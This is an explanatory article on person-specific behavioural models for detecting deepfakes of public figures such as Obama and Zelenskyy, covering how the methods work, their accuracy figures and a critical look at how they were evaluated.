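# Person-specific behavioural models as a defence against impersonation by AI

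## What is a person-specific behavioural model, and what can it catch?

A person-specific behavioural model is a statistical description of how one person moves, speaks or writes. Analysts build it from genuine recordings or texts of that person, called the protected person, and use it to test whether new material fits. It is one of several defences against deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they didn't. Most deepfake detectors look for traces that the software leaves, but a behavioural model compares the material with the usual behaviour of the person it supposedly shows, so each protected person needs their own model.

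The method relies on the habits a fake keeps from its driver, the person or program whose movements, speech or words it carries. Software can give the driver another person's face or voice, but the driver's way of nodding, pausing or building a sentence remains unless the software changes that too. A fake can therefore look or sound like the person it imitates without behaving like them. Two incidents from 2022 show the method's uses and limits.

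### The surrender video and the false Klitschko

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Hackers put a matching caption on the news channel Ukraine 24. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, described a recognisable head on a pale, motionless body and reported that Ukrainians ridiculed the video. Zelenskyy replied on Instagram and Meta took the video down, but it had already spread on social media and appeared briefly on Ukrainian television, according to Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*. Some of its flaws were in picture quality, which better software fixes, but the stillness was also wrong for Zelenskyy, who tends to gesture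 with his left arm while he talks.

The second incident is harder. In June 2022 someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. Michael Ludwig of Vienna was still convinced when his call ended and put out a press release about it. Franziska Giffey of Berlin grew suspicious only gradually. Her spokesperson described the first 15 minutes as completely unremarkable, according to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022). The caller had asked to speak Russian through a translator. *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022) pointed out that this was odd, because Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German. The caller then brought up refugees cheating the German benefits system and asked for help in sending Ukrainian men home to fight. Two Russian comedians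 later claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022).

The evidence suggests that the caller was not a deepfake, although Giffey called it one, as do Boháček and Farid. The journalist Daniel Laufer, whose analysis Meyer reports, found that published stills of the call matched frames of a genuine interview from April, including the facial expressions and background. He suggested that the callers had cut the interview into snippets and reassembled them live. The European Conservative's *Russian Pranksters Call European Mayors* also concluded that the comedians had used old footage rather than deepfake technology, and noted that "Klitschko" was wearing winter clothes in June. The news site stol.it instead reported that software matched the lips in the interview to the caller's words during the call. The few published stills cannot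 completely settle which account is right.

On either account, most or all of the movement the mayors saw was Klitschko's own, so a test of his facial movements and gestures might well have passed the call as genuine. The choice of language and the strange requests gave the caller away, and both came from the driver.

### Which behaviour each kind of fake replaces

The usefulness of a behavioural model depends on how much of the driver's behaviour remains in the fake, which varies a good deal with the technique.

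In a face-swap, the forger puts the protected person's face on a performance by someone else, the driver. A technology assessment for the German parliament, *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), defines it as an exchange of faces that leaves the facial expressions unchanged. The expressions, head movements, hands and (unless the forger also replaces the sound) voice are all the driver's, so a behavioural model has plenty to examine.

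In reenactment, the forger starts with the protected person's likeness and animates it with the movements of another person, the driver. Older papers call this a "puppet-master" fake. In 2020 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed a parody of the Queen's Christmas address that ended by revealing the actress whose facial features and lip movements had driven the Queen's face. Some systems transfer only the driver's expression, so the shoulders and hands may still be the protected person's, while others also transfer the driver's body movements.

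A lip-sync fake changes much less, because the forger alters only the mouth in a genuine video to match new audio. The brows, head tilt, posture and gestures are all authentic, so a test that looks only at those will tend to accept the fake. Boháček and Farid tested lip-sync fakes of Zelenskyy at a setting that accepted 95 per cent of genuine clips. Using arm and shoulder movement alone, they caught about 15 per cent of the fakes. Using the arms and face together, they caught 96 per cent, probably because the new mouth no longer moved in step with the rest of the body. That result comes from only two minutes of fake video, all from one company.

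Voice clones are synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A few minutes of recordings can now be enough to make one. In a 2019 case described in the Bundestag report, a manager at a British energy company sent 220,000 euros to a Hungarian account after a phone call in the cloned voice of his superior at the German parent company. The software mainly copies the sound of the voice, while the person using it supplies the words. If that person is speaking live through the software, much of the rhythm and intonation may also be theirs. If the software is reading out a script, it generates the rhythm itself by approximating how someone would say the line.

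Text written in a person's name has no face or voice to imitate. The forger, who may be a human or a language model, borrows a name and perhaps an address or a signature. Everything else that could identify the writer is behaviour, such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. The false Klitschko calls began with this kind of forgery. The invitation to Madrid came by email from an address outside the Ukrainian government's domain, and according to The European Conservative, nobody in the mayor's office seems to have checked it. Checking the address would have stopped the call before anyone had to judge whether the face on it was real.

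### Three approaches to detection

Boháček and Farid classify methods for detecting fake video as learning-based, artifact-based or identity-based. In practice, the three differ in what the analyst has to know beforehand.

A learning-based detector learns to tell real videos from fakes by training on many examples of both. It can pick up very subtle traces, but it often fails on fakes unlike those it trained on, and resizing or recompressing a video can defeat it. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, cite the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019 and 2020, in which 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars in prizes. The organisers supplied 23,654 real videos and 104,500 fakes. On 4,000 unseen videos, half of them fake, the best entry was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Boháček and Farid also ran a top detector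 from that contest on the Zelenskyy surrender video, a fake that Ukrainians had laughed at, and its accuracy was 1.7 per cent. This was a single one-minute video, and the detector dates from 2020.

An artifact-based detector tests for a known flaw in synthesised video, such as errors in the faint change in skin colour that comes with each heartbeat. Some of these flaws are hard for forgers to hide. But each test can catch only the fakes that have the flaw, and often a person has to mark up the video by hand before the test can run.

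Both are general detectors, which look for signs of synthesis in anyone's image or voice without using any information about the particular person. The Bundestag report, updated in August 2025, found that some detectors score 90 per cent or more on their own test material but do much worse when the images, the compression or the forgery method changes. It describes building a detector that works regardless of technique as an unsolved problem.

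Behavioural models are identity-based detectors, which need genuine material from one person and can be trained without any fakes. They do not depend on a particular flaw in the software that makes fakes, so new software does not automatically make them obsolete. Boháček and Farid argue that they also stand up better to recompression and deliberate evasion. However, each person needs a separate model, usually built from hours of video. Behaviour also changes with the occasion. A president may be stiffer in a formal address than in an unscripted interview, and a model trained only on the address may not recognise the interview as genuine.

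### "Is this synthetic?" and "is this that person?"

General detectors and behavioural models answer different questions, and there are ordinary cases in which the answers come apart.

In 2019 David Beckham appeared in a malaria campaign in nine languages. Software adjusted his facial movements to fit each translation, though the voices were not his. The video is synthetic but legitimate, because Beckham took part in it. A general detector that works well should still flag it. Candidates in some elections have also commissioned flattering AI versions of themselves, which the Bundestag report calls softfakes.

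In the opposite case, the impersonator uses no AI. In 2021 the comedians behind the Klitschko calls, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, deceived politicians by posing as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Observers suspected a deepfake. According to an account carried by Zeus News, Stolyarov said he had played Volkov himself, in make-up: "I just had some brushes and some colors and that was enough." A general detector would correctly have found nothing synthetic in the picture. A model of how Volkov talks and moves could have caught Stolyarov, just as it might catch a face-swap driven by Stolyarov, because the behaviour is the same in both.

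This is the strongest argument for testing identity, but a behavioural model cannot tell whether the person agreed to the video. It might well reject the Beckham clips, whose mouth movements follow other people's speech, and it might accept a Klitschko interview that someone had cut up and replayed. It also doesn't help when a genuine picture is given a false description. In February 2022 a photograph of Klitschko with a machine gun spread as proof that he was fighting at the front, but Human Rights Watch noted that it came from a training session the year before.

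A behavioural model can also help when someone dismisses a real video as fake. In 2022, people claimed without any basis that President Biden's video addresses were deepfakes hiding his death or incapacity. If a general detector finds no traces of synthesis, a sceptic may conclude that the fake is very good. A behavioural model can show that the speaker moves and talks as Biden does, which is at least positive evidence that the speaker is Biden.

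### Scores, thresholds and errors

Building a model begins with enrolment. Analysts collect genuine material from the protected person, measure features of it (the angle of the head, say, or the frequency of certain words) and store the measurements as a numerical template. Some systems instead keep a reference set of genuine recordings or texts and compare each questioned item with those directly. Both kinds of system produce a score for how well the item fits. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score at which an item passes.

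The system can make two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when it judges that genuine material is not the protected person's, and a false acceptance occurs when it judges that a fake is genuine. In an invented example, a system scores five genuine recordings and five fakes from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a closer fit.

| | Scores | Threshold 45 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
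| Genuine recordings | 92, 85, 78, 66, 48 | 0 of 5 rejected | 1 of 5 rejected | 2 of 5 rejected |
| Fakes | 71, 55, 40, 31, 20 | 2 of 5 accepted | 1 of 5 accepted | 0 of 5 accepted |

Raising the threshold rejects more fakes but also more genuine recordings. Their scores overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors. A bank that approves transfers by video call might choose 75 and accept that it will annoy some genuine customers by rejecting them. A newsroom deciding whether to denounce a president's speech as fake might prefer 45, to lower the risk of denouncing a genuine one.

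Researchers often want one number that does not depend on this choice. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common. In this example the EER is 20 per cent, at a threshold of 60. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine item scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every genuine item scores higher than every fake. The table gives 25 pairings of a genuine recording with a fake. The genuine recording scores higher in all but three of them, which pair the genuine 66 with the fake 71 and the genuine 48 with the fakes 71 and 55, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88.

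The AUC and the equal error rate are useful for comparing systems but can mislead anyone who has to use one. The newsroom cannot work out where to set its threshold from a high AUC, and few organisations would want to operate at the equal error rate. Neither figure accounts for how rare fakes are among the items people check, and both depend on which fakes the researchers tested. Boháček and Farid had only three minutes of fake Zelenskyy video, so they added genuine footage of other people to their tests. They reasoned that a fake moves like its driver, so another person's real movements can stand in for it. That is sensible for face-swaps and reenactments, but much less so for lip-sync fakes, where most of the movement is the protected person's own.

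Many video systems also score short clips rather than whole recordings, and Boháček and Farid's clips are ten seconds long. If a system accepts 95 per cent of genuine clips, a genuine ten-minute speech cut into sixty clips will produce about three rejections. Without a rule for combining the clip scores into one verdict, the system would cast doubt on almost every long genuine speech.

Finally, papers differ on what "positive" means. Boháček and Farid define a true positive as a real video that the system correctly accepts. In work on general detectors, a true positive is more often a fake that the detector has found. A "false positive rate of 1 per cent" can therefore mean that one fake in a hundred gets through, or that one genuine recording in a hundred gets flagged. Readers need to check each paper's definition before comparing its figures with those in other papers.

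## How do models built from a leader's facial movements and gestures work?

In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) built a separate behavioural model for each of five American politicians: Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They assumed that people have distinct, though probably not unique, ways of moving the face and head while they talk. Boháček and Farid give the example of Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. An impersonator is unlikely to do the same, and the new mouth movements in a lip-sync fake may not fit the tilt of Obama's head.

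### Measuring the face

A free toolkit, OpenFace2, tracks the face through the video and estimates the strength of 17 action units (AUs) in every frame. An action unit is a small visible movement of the face, such as raising the inner eyebrow, numbered according to a coding scheme by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. AU12 raises the corners of the lips, as in a smile. AU15 lowers them, and AU14 makes a dimple. Agarwal and colleagues dropped blinking because it did not distinguish people well enough, which left 16 action units.

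They added four measurements to these: the up-and-down tilt of the head, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. They left out side-to-side head turns because these depend on whether the speaker is facing one person or a crowd.

The researchers used only passages of at least ten seconds in which the politician talked throughout, no other face was visible and the camera hardly moved. For Obama, 18.9 hours of video yielded 12.5 hours of usable material, in 972 segments. They then cut each segment into ten-second clips, starting a new clip every five frames, or every sixth of a second. Neighbouring clips therefore overlap almost completely, which is why the 12.5 hours produced 207,590 clips. The overlap is harmless here but causes problems in the later Zelenskyy study.

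### Turning movement into correlations

The model ignores how much a person smiles or nods. It uses the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. A value near 1 means that they rise and fall in step, a value near −1 means that one rises as the other falls, and a value near 0 means that there is no consistent straight-line relation. For measurements x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is:

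r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In an invented example, two speakers tilt their heads identically over five moments, and each smiles at five different strengths from 0 to 4.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilt of both speakers (degrees, up is positive) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Smile, speaker A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Smile, speaker B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

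The average tilt is 0 and the average smile is 2. For speaker A, the numerator is 4 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 8 = 18 and the denominator is √(40 × 10) = 20, so the correlation is 0.9. For speaker B, the numerator is −4 + 2 + 0 + 4 − 8 = −6 and the denominator is again 20, so the correlation is −0.3. The speakers smile equally often and equally broadly, but only A tends to smile with the head up. If B drives a face-swap of A, the video will show A's face with a correlation of −0.3, far from A's usual 0.9.

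A real ten-second clip has 300 frames instead of five moments, and 20 measurements instead of two. The measurements form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the software reduces each clip to a list of 190 correlations.

### Deciding what counts as normal

Each clip is now a point in a 190-dimensional space, and genuine clips of one person should lie fairly close together. Agarwal and colleagues marked out the region where they lie with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns the boundary of a category from examples of that category alone. An ordinary two-class SVM would also need examples of fakes, and the researchers argued that collecting a broad set is impractical when the techniques keep changing. They also found that lip-sync fakes of Obama lay much closer to genuine Obama clips than to clips of random people, so a classifier trained to separate Obama from random people would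 have accepted nearly all of the fakes.

The SVM gives a new clip x the following score:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

The xᵢ are training clips that the method keeps as reference points, and αᵢ is the weight of each. The exponential term is close to 1 when the new clip is very similar to a stored one and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. If the weighted sum exceeds the cut-off ρ, the score is positive and the clip passes. The setting γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, so with a large γ, only clips very close to a stored clip pass. The setting ν limits the share of training clips that may fall outside the boundary.

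The researchers chose γ and ν by checking how well the model separated each politician from a tenth of the clips of random people, so tuning the model requires some footage of other people. They scored a whole segment by the median score of its clips, which keeps a long genuine speech from being rejected because a few clips fail by chance.

### How well the Obama model worked

The researchers tested the model on genuine footage of 1,004 other people, on comedians who impersonate Obama, and on the main kinds of fake. They made the face-swaps and reenactments with the comedians as drivers, so those fakes carried the movements of people already trying to behave like Obama. *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (Agarwal, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives these results. The two right-hand columns show the share of genuine material the model recognised at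 a threshold that let through 1 per cent of the fakes or other people.

| Obama compared with | AUC, ten-second clips | AUC, whole segments | Genuine clips recognised | Genuine segments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% | 78% |
| Comic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 56% | 97% |
| Face-swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 61% | 96% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 30% | 70% |
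| Reenactments | 0.97 | 1.00 | 40% | 93% |

The comedians were barely harder to tell from Obama than random people were, which supports the idea that the correlations are hard to imitate by watching him. Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect, as expected, because most of the movement in them is genuine.

The model performs much worse at a strict threshold than its AUC suggests. Reenactments have the highest AUC in the table, but a threshold that stops 99 per cent of reenacted clips also rejects 60 per cent of genuine ones. A few fakes must score very well, and the threshold has to be high enough to stop them. The model is too unreliable to use on single clips at that threshold.

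Results are far better for whole segments, but the tests included only 12 face-swap segments and 20 reenactment segments. With so few, a threshold that lets through at most 1 per cent of fakes must let through none. The 96 and 93 per cent figures therefore show that the model could separate those particular fakes from most of Obama's speeches, but they cannot establish an error rate as low as 1 per cent.

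The researchers improved the results for lip-sync fakes by using fewer correlations. They started with the most useful one and kept adding whichever helped most, and accuracy peaked at 29. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for lip-sync clips and fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93, for face-swaps. The five most useful correlations all involved the mouth. But the researchers chose the correlations using a tenth of the clips of fakes, impersonators and other people, so the gain came partly from tuning the model on the same kinds of fakes as those in the test. A new lip-sync technique might leave different correlations intact.

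The 29-correlation model performed almost as well on compressed videos. When the researchers re-saved the videos at much lower quality, the AUC for lip-sync clips fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and the others fell by at most 0.02. This matters because social media platforms recompress what people upload. Clip length had a larger effect. Averaged over all the tests, the AUC was 0.80 for two-second clips, 0.91 for five seconds, 0.96 for ten, 0.97 for fifteen and 0.98 for twenty. The correlations are stable only when a clip contains enough movement, so the method suits speeches better than short snippets.

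The researchers also ran a general detector trained on the FaceForensics++ collection of manipulated videos. On the higher-quality videos, its AUC was 0.84 for face-swaps, 0.53 for reenactments and 0.50 for lip-sync fakes. It was useful only for face-swaps, which were among the fakes in its training data. The comparison somewhat favours the behavioural model, because the researchers did not retrain the detector on their own material and it classified single frames.

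For the other four politicians, average AUCs on ten-second clips ranged from 0.92 for Trump to 0.98 for Warren. At the strict threshold, the Trump model recognised between 30 and 39 per cent of his genuine clips, and the Warren model between 75 and 97 per cent of hers. Some people may have more distinctive habits than others, but the test material for Warren included less than three minutes of impersonators and about as much face-swap video, so her high figures are the least certain.

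### When the setting changes

The researchers built Obama's model from his weekly addresses, in which he spoke straight to the camera. They first tested it on videos from other occasions in which he still faced the camera, including the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death and a promotional video. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.91 for clips and from 0.99 to 0.98 for segments.

The researchers then tested the model on interviews. In some, Obama was looking at the interviewer, and in one live interview he paused more and often looked down while he thought. The researchers obtained 1.5 hours of usable segments from 4.1 hours of video. The AUC for clips fell to 0.61, close to chance. Using whole segments raised it only to 0.66, because taking the median of many clips evens out random variation but can't correct a shift in the same direction across nearly all of them. After the researchers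 added interviews to the training material, the AUC recovered to 0.82 for clips and 0.87 for segments, still well below the original results.

This is the most important limitation in the study, because politicians routinely give interviews. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to behaviour, but also warned that the action units become less reliable when the speaker keeps looking away from the camera. Other research supports that warning. According to *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses*, detection in earlier systems became seriously worse once the head turned more than 15 to 20 degrees. *Py-Feat*, which describes a different toolkit from OpenFace, reports a smaller effect, but at 45 degrees its detection of four action units, including AU12 (the smile), dropped substantially.

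The interview result may therefore reflect a change in how Obama moved, a change in how the software measured his movements, or both. Retraining on interview clips would not separate these effects, because the model would learn both his interview manner and the measurement errors that come with a turned head. Filming the same interview from the front and from the side would help, because any difference between the two recordings would come from the measurement.

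Even from the front, OpenFace measures some movements poorly. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* cites a test in which its estimates had an average agreement of 0.73 with human coders, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.85 for AU12 but only 0.39 for AU15, which appears in two of the five most useful Obama correlations. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* found that OpenFace beat chance overall but had trouble with AU14, which appears in another of the five. A poor measurement can still help identify Obama if the software makes the same errors every time, because those errors become part of his template. However, new lighting or a new camera angle could change the errors even if his behaviour stayed the same.

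Agarwal suggests collecting more varied video or building separate models for different settings. In the thesis, Agarwal also acknowledges that building a new model for each person takes considerable effort and that 20 hand-picked measurements are probably not the best for telling many people apart. Newer learned systems such as *MOTIF* (2026) need no training on the protected person, only a set of reference videos.

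### Adding arms and voice

Boháček and Farid extended the method in 2022 to protect Zelenskyy. They kept the 20 face and head measurements and added 12 for the arms, the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. To make videos with different framing comparable, they expressed each position relative to a box centred on the speaker's chest, eight head-heights wide and six high. They also added eight voice measurements, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies.

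The 40 measurements give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 correlations for each ten-second clip. Many of these link different parts of the body, so the model can capture, for instance, that Zelenskyy's head usually moves with his hands. A one-class SVM again learned which correlations were normal, this time from 506 minutes of genuine video in four settings: 207 minutes of press briefings, 161 minutes in an armchair, 91 minutes of public addresses and 47 minutes in a bunker. Training the model on several settings was a sensible response to the problem with Obama's interviews.

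The next table shows the percentage of clips the model correctly rejected at a threshold that accepted about 95 per cent of genuine clips.

| Measurements | Other world leaders | People in FaceForensics++ | Lip-sync fakes of Zelenskyy | Fake found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 95.2 | 86.9 | 19.4 | 89.9 |
| Arms | 69.1 | 66.1 | 15.2 | 30.8 |
| Voice | 54.4 | no sound | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Face and arms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
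| Arms and voice | 99.1 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| Face and voice | 99.9 | 78.1 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| All three | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With all three combined, the model also rejected every fake and every clip of another person at a threshold that accepted 99.9 per cent of genuine clips. Taken at face value, this means it almost never made either kind of error.

### How far to trust the 100 per cent

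Only three minutes of the material that the model rejected showed a fake Zelenskyy. Two of those minutes came from three lip-sync clips made by the company Colossyan, and the third was the surrender video. The rest showed other people, with 57 minutes of seven leaders and 63 minutes of 250 people from FaceForensics++. Footage of other people is a poor substitute for lip-sync fakes.

Because the clips overlap, three minutes of fakes produced several hundred test items. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) measured how little such overlap adds in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, letting neighbouring windows share 75 per cent of their data gave almost four times as many test items but less than twice as much information. Boháček and Farid's neighbouring clips share about 98 per cent. Their fakes consist of only four videos, with at most 18 ten-second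 stretches that do not overlap. A method that missed half of all such videos would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time.

There is even less evidence that adding the voice improved detection of lip-sync fakes from 96 to 100 per cent. Two minutes of video in three pieces yield roughly 540 clips, so the 4-point improvement amounts to about 20 clips. If those clips were consecutive, they could all have come from the same 15 seconds.

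The way the researchers divided the genuine video is a more serious problem. They assigned individual clips at random, 80 per cent to training, 10 per cent to setting the threshold and 10 per cent to testing. The paper describes the clips as overlapping "by 1/6-s", but a total of 157,746 clips from 506 minutes only makes sense if a new clip started every sixth of a second. Each clip therefore shares 59/60 of its footage with the next. For a typical test clip, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours was in the training set. The model was therefore tested on genuine clips almost identical to ones in its training set.

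Researchers in other fields have measured how much this can matter. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) trained software to recognise people's activities from sensor data and compared random splits with splits that kept related recordings together. The closest parallel is their data from motion sensors in a home, where neighbouring windows shared 29 of 30 sensor events. Balanced accuracy was 93 per cent with a random split and 60 per cent when training and test data came from different days. For sensors worn on the body, testing on people who were not in the training data lowered it from 91 to 86 per cent in one collection and from 98 to 85 in another. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) found that overlapping windows also inflated results for phone recordings from underground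 mines. These studies show that the effect can be large, but none involves deepfakes, so we cannot infer from them how large it is for Zelenskyy.

Boháček and Farid set the threshold with genuine clips that had near-copies in the training set, which makes the model look better at accepting genuine video than it would be on a new speech. Those clips probably scored higher than clips from a new speech would, so the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of them may be too strict for everyday use. The model did reject all the fakes at that threshold, and the fakes were not in the training set, but it is unknown how much genuine video from new speeches it would also reject. If the researchers lowered the threshold until the model accepted 95 per cent of clips from new speeches, some fakes might pass as well.

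A model that stored its training clips and accepted only near-copies of them would score perfectly on this test, but it would reject genuine new videos of Zelenskyy. The results suggest that the face-only model was not doing this, because it accepted about 80 per cent of the lip-sync clips, which were not in its training data. Combining face and arms raised the share of lip-sync clips caught from under 20 per cent to 96 per cent. The combined model may have detected that the mouth was out of step with the arms, but the face-only model already compared the mouth with the brows and head and rarely detected a mismatch. Alternatively, adding hundreds of correlations may have drawn the boundary so tightly around the training clips that almost any new video fell outside it. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

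Boháček and Farid repeated the random split ten times and averaged the results, but this does not help, because every split puts near-identical clips in both the training and test sets. Agarwal and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2019 by keeping each segment entirely in one set, although segments from the same address could still be divided between the two. Their figures for Obama look less impressive than those for Zelenskyy, but are probably a better guide to how such a model would perform on new video.

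### Habit or camera setting?

Boháček and Farid trained 4,000 classifiers on random sets of ten correlations and compared their accuracy to find out which correlations were most useful. The most useful one linked the horizontal movement of the right elbow with that of the right shoulder. They attribute this to Zelenskyy's habit of gesturing with his left arm and letting the right one hang, which makes the right elbow follow the shoulder as he sways. Another of the top five linked AU12 with AU15, which they connect to a slightly lopsided smile. They concluded that forgers would find such specific patterns hard to copy.

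These explanations are plausible but uncertain. In the earlier version of the study, which had no voice measurements, the same elbow and shoulder pair ranked only ninth, while the corresponding pair on the left, the arm he supposedly gestures with, ranked fourth. The most useful correlations in that version mostly linked head tilt with elbow and wrist height, which the researchers attributed to nodding while gesturing. A ranking that changes this much between versions is weak evidence for any particular habit. The smile is also hard to confirm from these measurements, because OpenFace gives one strength for each action unit and does not separate the left and right sides of the mouth.

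The framing of the picture could also explain why Zelenskyy's right elbow and shoulder appear to move together. Boháček and Farid used Google's BlazePose software to find the joints. Bazarevsky, Grishchenko and colleagues (2020), in *BlazePose*, trained it on images with parts of the body covered, so that it would estimate the positions of hidden joints. It can follow a person even when most of the body is outside the picture. If a desk or the edge of the frame hides the elbow, the software has to estimate its position from the visible parts of the body, and the shoulder is the nearest. The estimated elbow would then move with the shoulder, whatever his arm was doing. BlazePose also estimates whether each joint is visible, but Boháček and Farid mention no step that removed hidden joints.

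Even when both arms are in view, the furniture may affect the result. A man resting his elbow on an armchair moves differently from the same man standing at a lectern. Most of Zelenskyy's footage came from a few recurring settings, while the other leaders sat in different rooms in front of different cameras. A model could distinguish him from the others quite well by learning his usual seating and framing. It would then flag genuine footage of him as fake when he appeared somewhere new, and it might accept an impostor who copied the chair and camera position.

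Simple explanations are also less convincing because the model needs so many correlations. In the earlier version, a classifier using the ten most useful correlations was only 59 per cent accurate on other leaders and fakes of Zelenskyy, and one using the top twenty was 63 per cent accurate. With all 496, accuracy reached 99.9 per cent. The differences between Zelenskyy and the others are spread over hundreds of small relationships, and nobody has checked how many of these reflect his behaviour rather than the room he was filmed in.

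Boháček and Farid had enough footage to train the model on three of the four settings and test it on the fourth, but they reported no such test. It would have been a better test because it would have removed the near-copies and shown whether his habits carry over between settings, such as from the armchair to the bunker. They have kept the trained model from the public so that forgers cannot practise against it, but they offered to share the training videos, so other researchers could still run the test.

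## Can a model learn to recognise someone from a few clips, and is it measuring behaviour?

The models of Obama and Zelenskyy each required hours of footage of one man and can protect only him. Several research groups have since each trained a single neural network on thousands of speakers and used it for everyone. The protected person need not be among those speakers, because enrolling them only means running a few genuine videos of them through the trained network. However, *ExposeAnyone* (2026), whose tests include fakes from the video generator Sora 2, still adapts a model to each person.

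A shared network makes it much easier to protect each person, but it is harder to tell what the network responds to. The Obama model used only correlations between movements, which reveal little about what he looks like. A network that learns its own features will use anything that distinguishes one speaker from another, which can include the shape of a face as well as how it moves.

### How a shared encoder works

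An encoder is a network that turns a short clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers often train it on VoxCeleb2, a public collection of interview clips of about 6,000 people. Training, which requires no fake clips, adjusts the encoder so that embeddings of the same person move closer together and embeddings of different people move apart. After enough training, the embeddings of a new person's clips should also be close together.

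*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps of POI-Forensics. The system cuts the questioned video into three-second segments and computes two embeddings for each, one from 25 frames of the face and one from the sound. It compares each segment with every segment in a reference set of at least ten genuine videos of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 segments.

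Many systems make this comparison with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. POI-Forensics uses distance instead:

S(c, i) = −‖x(c) − x(i)‖² / τ

Here x(c) is the embedding of the questioned segment, x(i) is the embedding of a reference segment, and the constant τ = 0.01 sets the scale. Identical embeddings score 0, and embeddings that are further apart have more negative scores. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures agree on which match is closest, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(x, y).

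The system keeps only the best match in the reference set R:

S_best(c) = max S(c, i), over all i in R

Taking the best match works well for people whose manner changes with the occasion. A segment from an interview only has to resemble one earlier interview, even if it looks nothing like the speeches. But a fake also only has to resemble one of the hundred segments.

Finally, the system adjusts the score for how much this person normally varies:

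Ŝ(c) = (S_best(c) − μ) / σ

To find μ and σ, it scores the person's own reference segments in the same way, comparing each only with segments from other videos. The average of those scores is μ and their standard deviation is σ.

In an invented example, two protected people both have a μ of −40. One behaves consistently, with a σ of 10, and the other varies more, with a σ of 25. A questioned segment with a best match of −65 gets an adjusted score of −2.5 for the consistent person and −1.0 for the variable one. If genuine scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of −1.28 rejects 10 per cent of genuine segments for either person. The questioned segment fails for the consistent person but passes for the variable one. The adjustment therefore equalises the rate of false rejections, but people who vary more get weaker protection against fakes.

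POI-Forensics calculates adjusted scores for the picture, the sound and the two together, takes the lowest, and averages the results over the whole video. *MOTIF* instead scores a video by the closest match between any three-second window in it and any window in the reference set, so a real speech with one faked sentence could pass because of its genuine parts.

### How few clips are enough?

*Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind, built around an encoder called Behavior-Net. An existing network first summarises the head position and expression in each frame as 256 numbers. Behavior-Net then turns these numbers from 100 frames, or four seconds, into one embedding. An ordinary face-recognition network produces a second embedding from the same clip.

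The system searches the enrolled people for the closest match to the face and, separately, to the behaviour. It accepts the clip if both searches find the same person and the face match is close enough. Agarwal and colleagues tried it on a YouTube video that put Tom Cruise's face on the comedian Bill Hader, so the face should match Cruise and the behaviour should match Hader. The system classified this video and two other face-swaps from the internet with 100 per cent accuracy.

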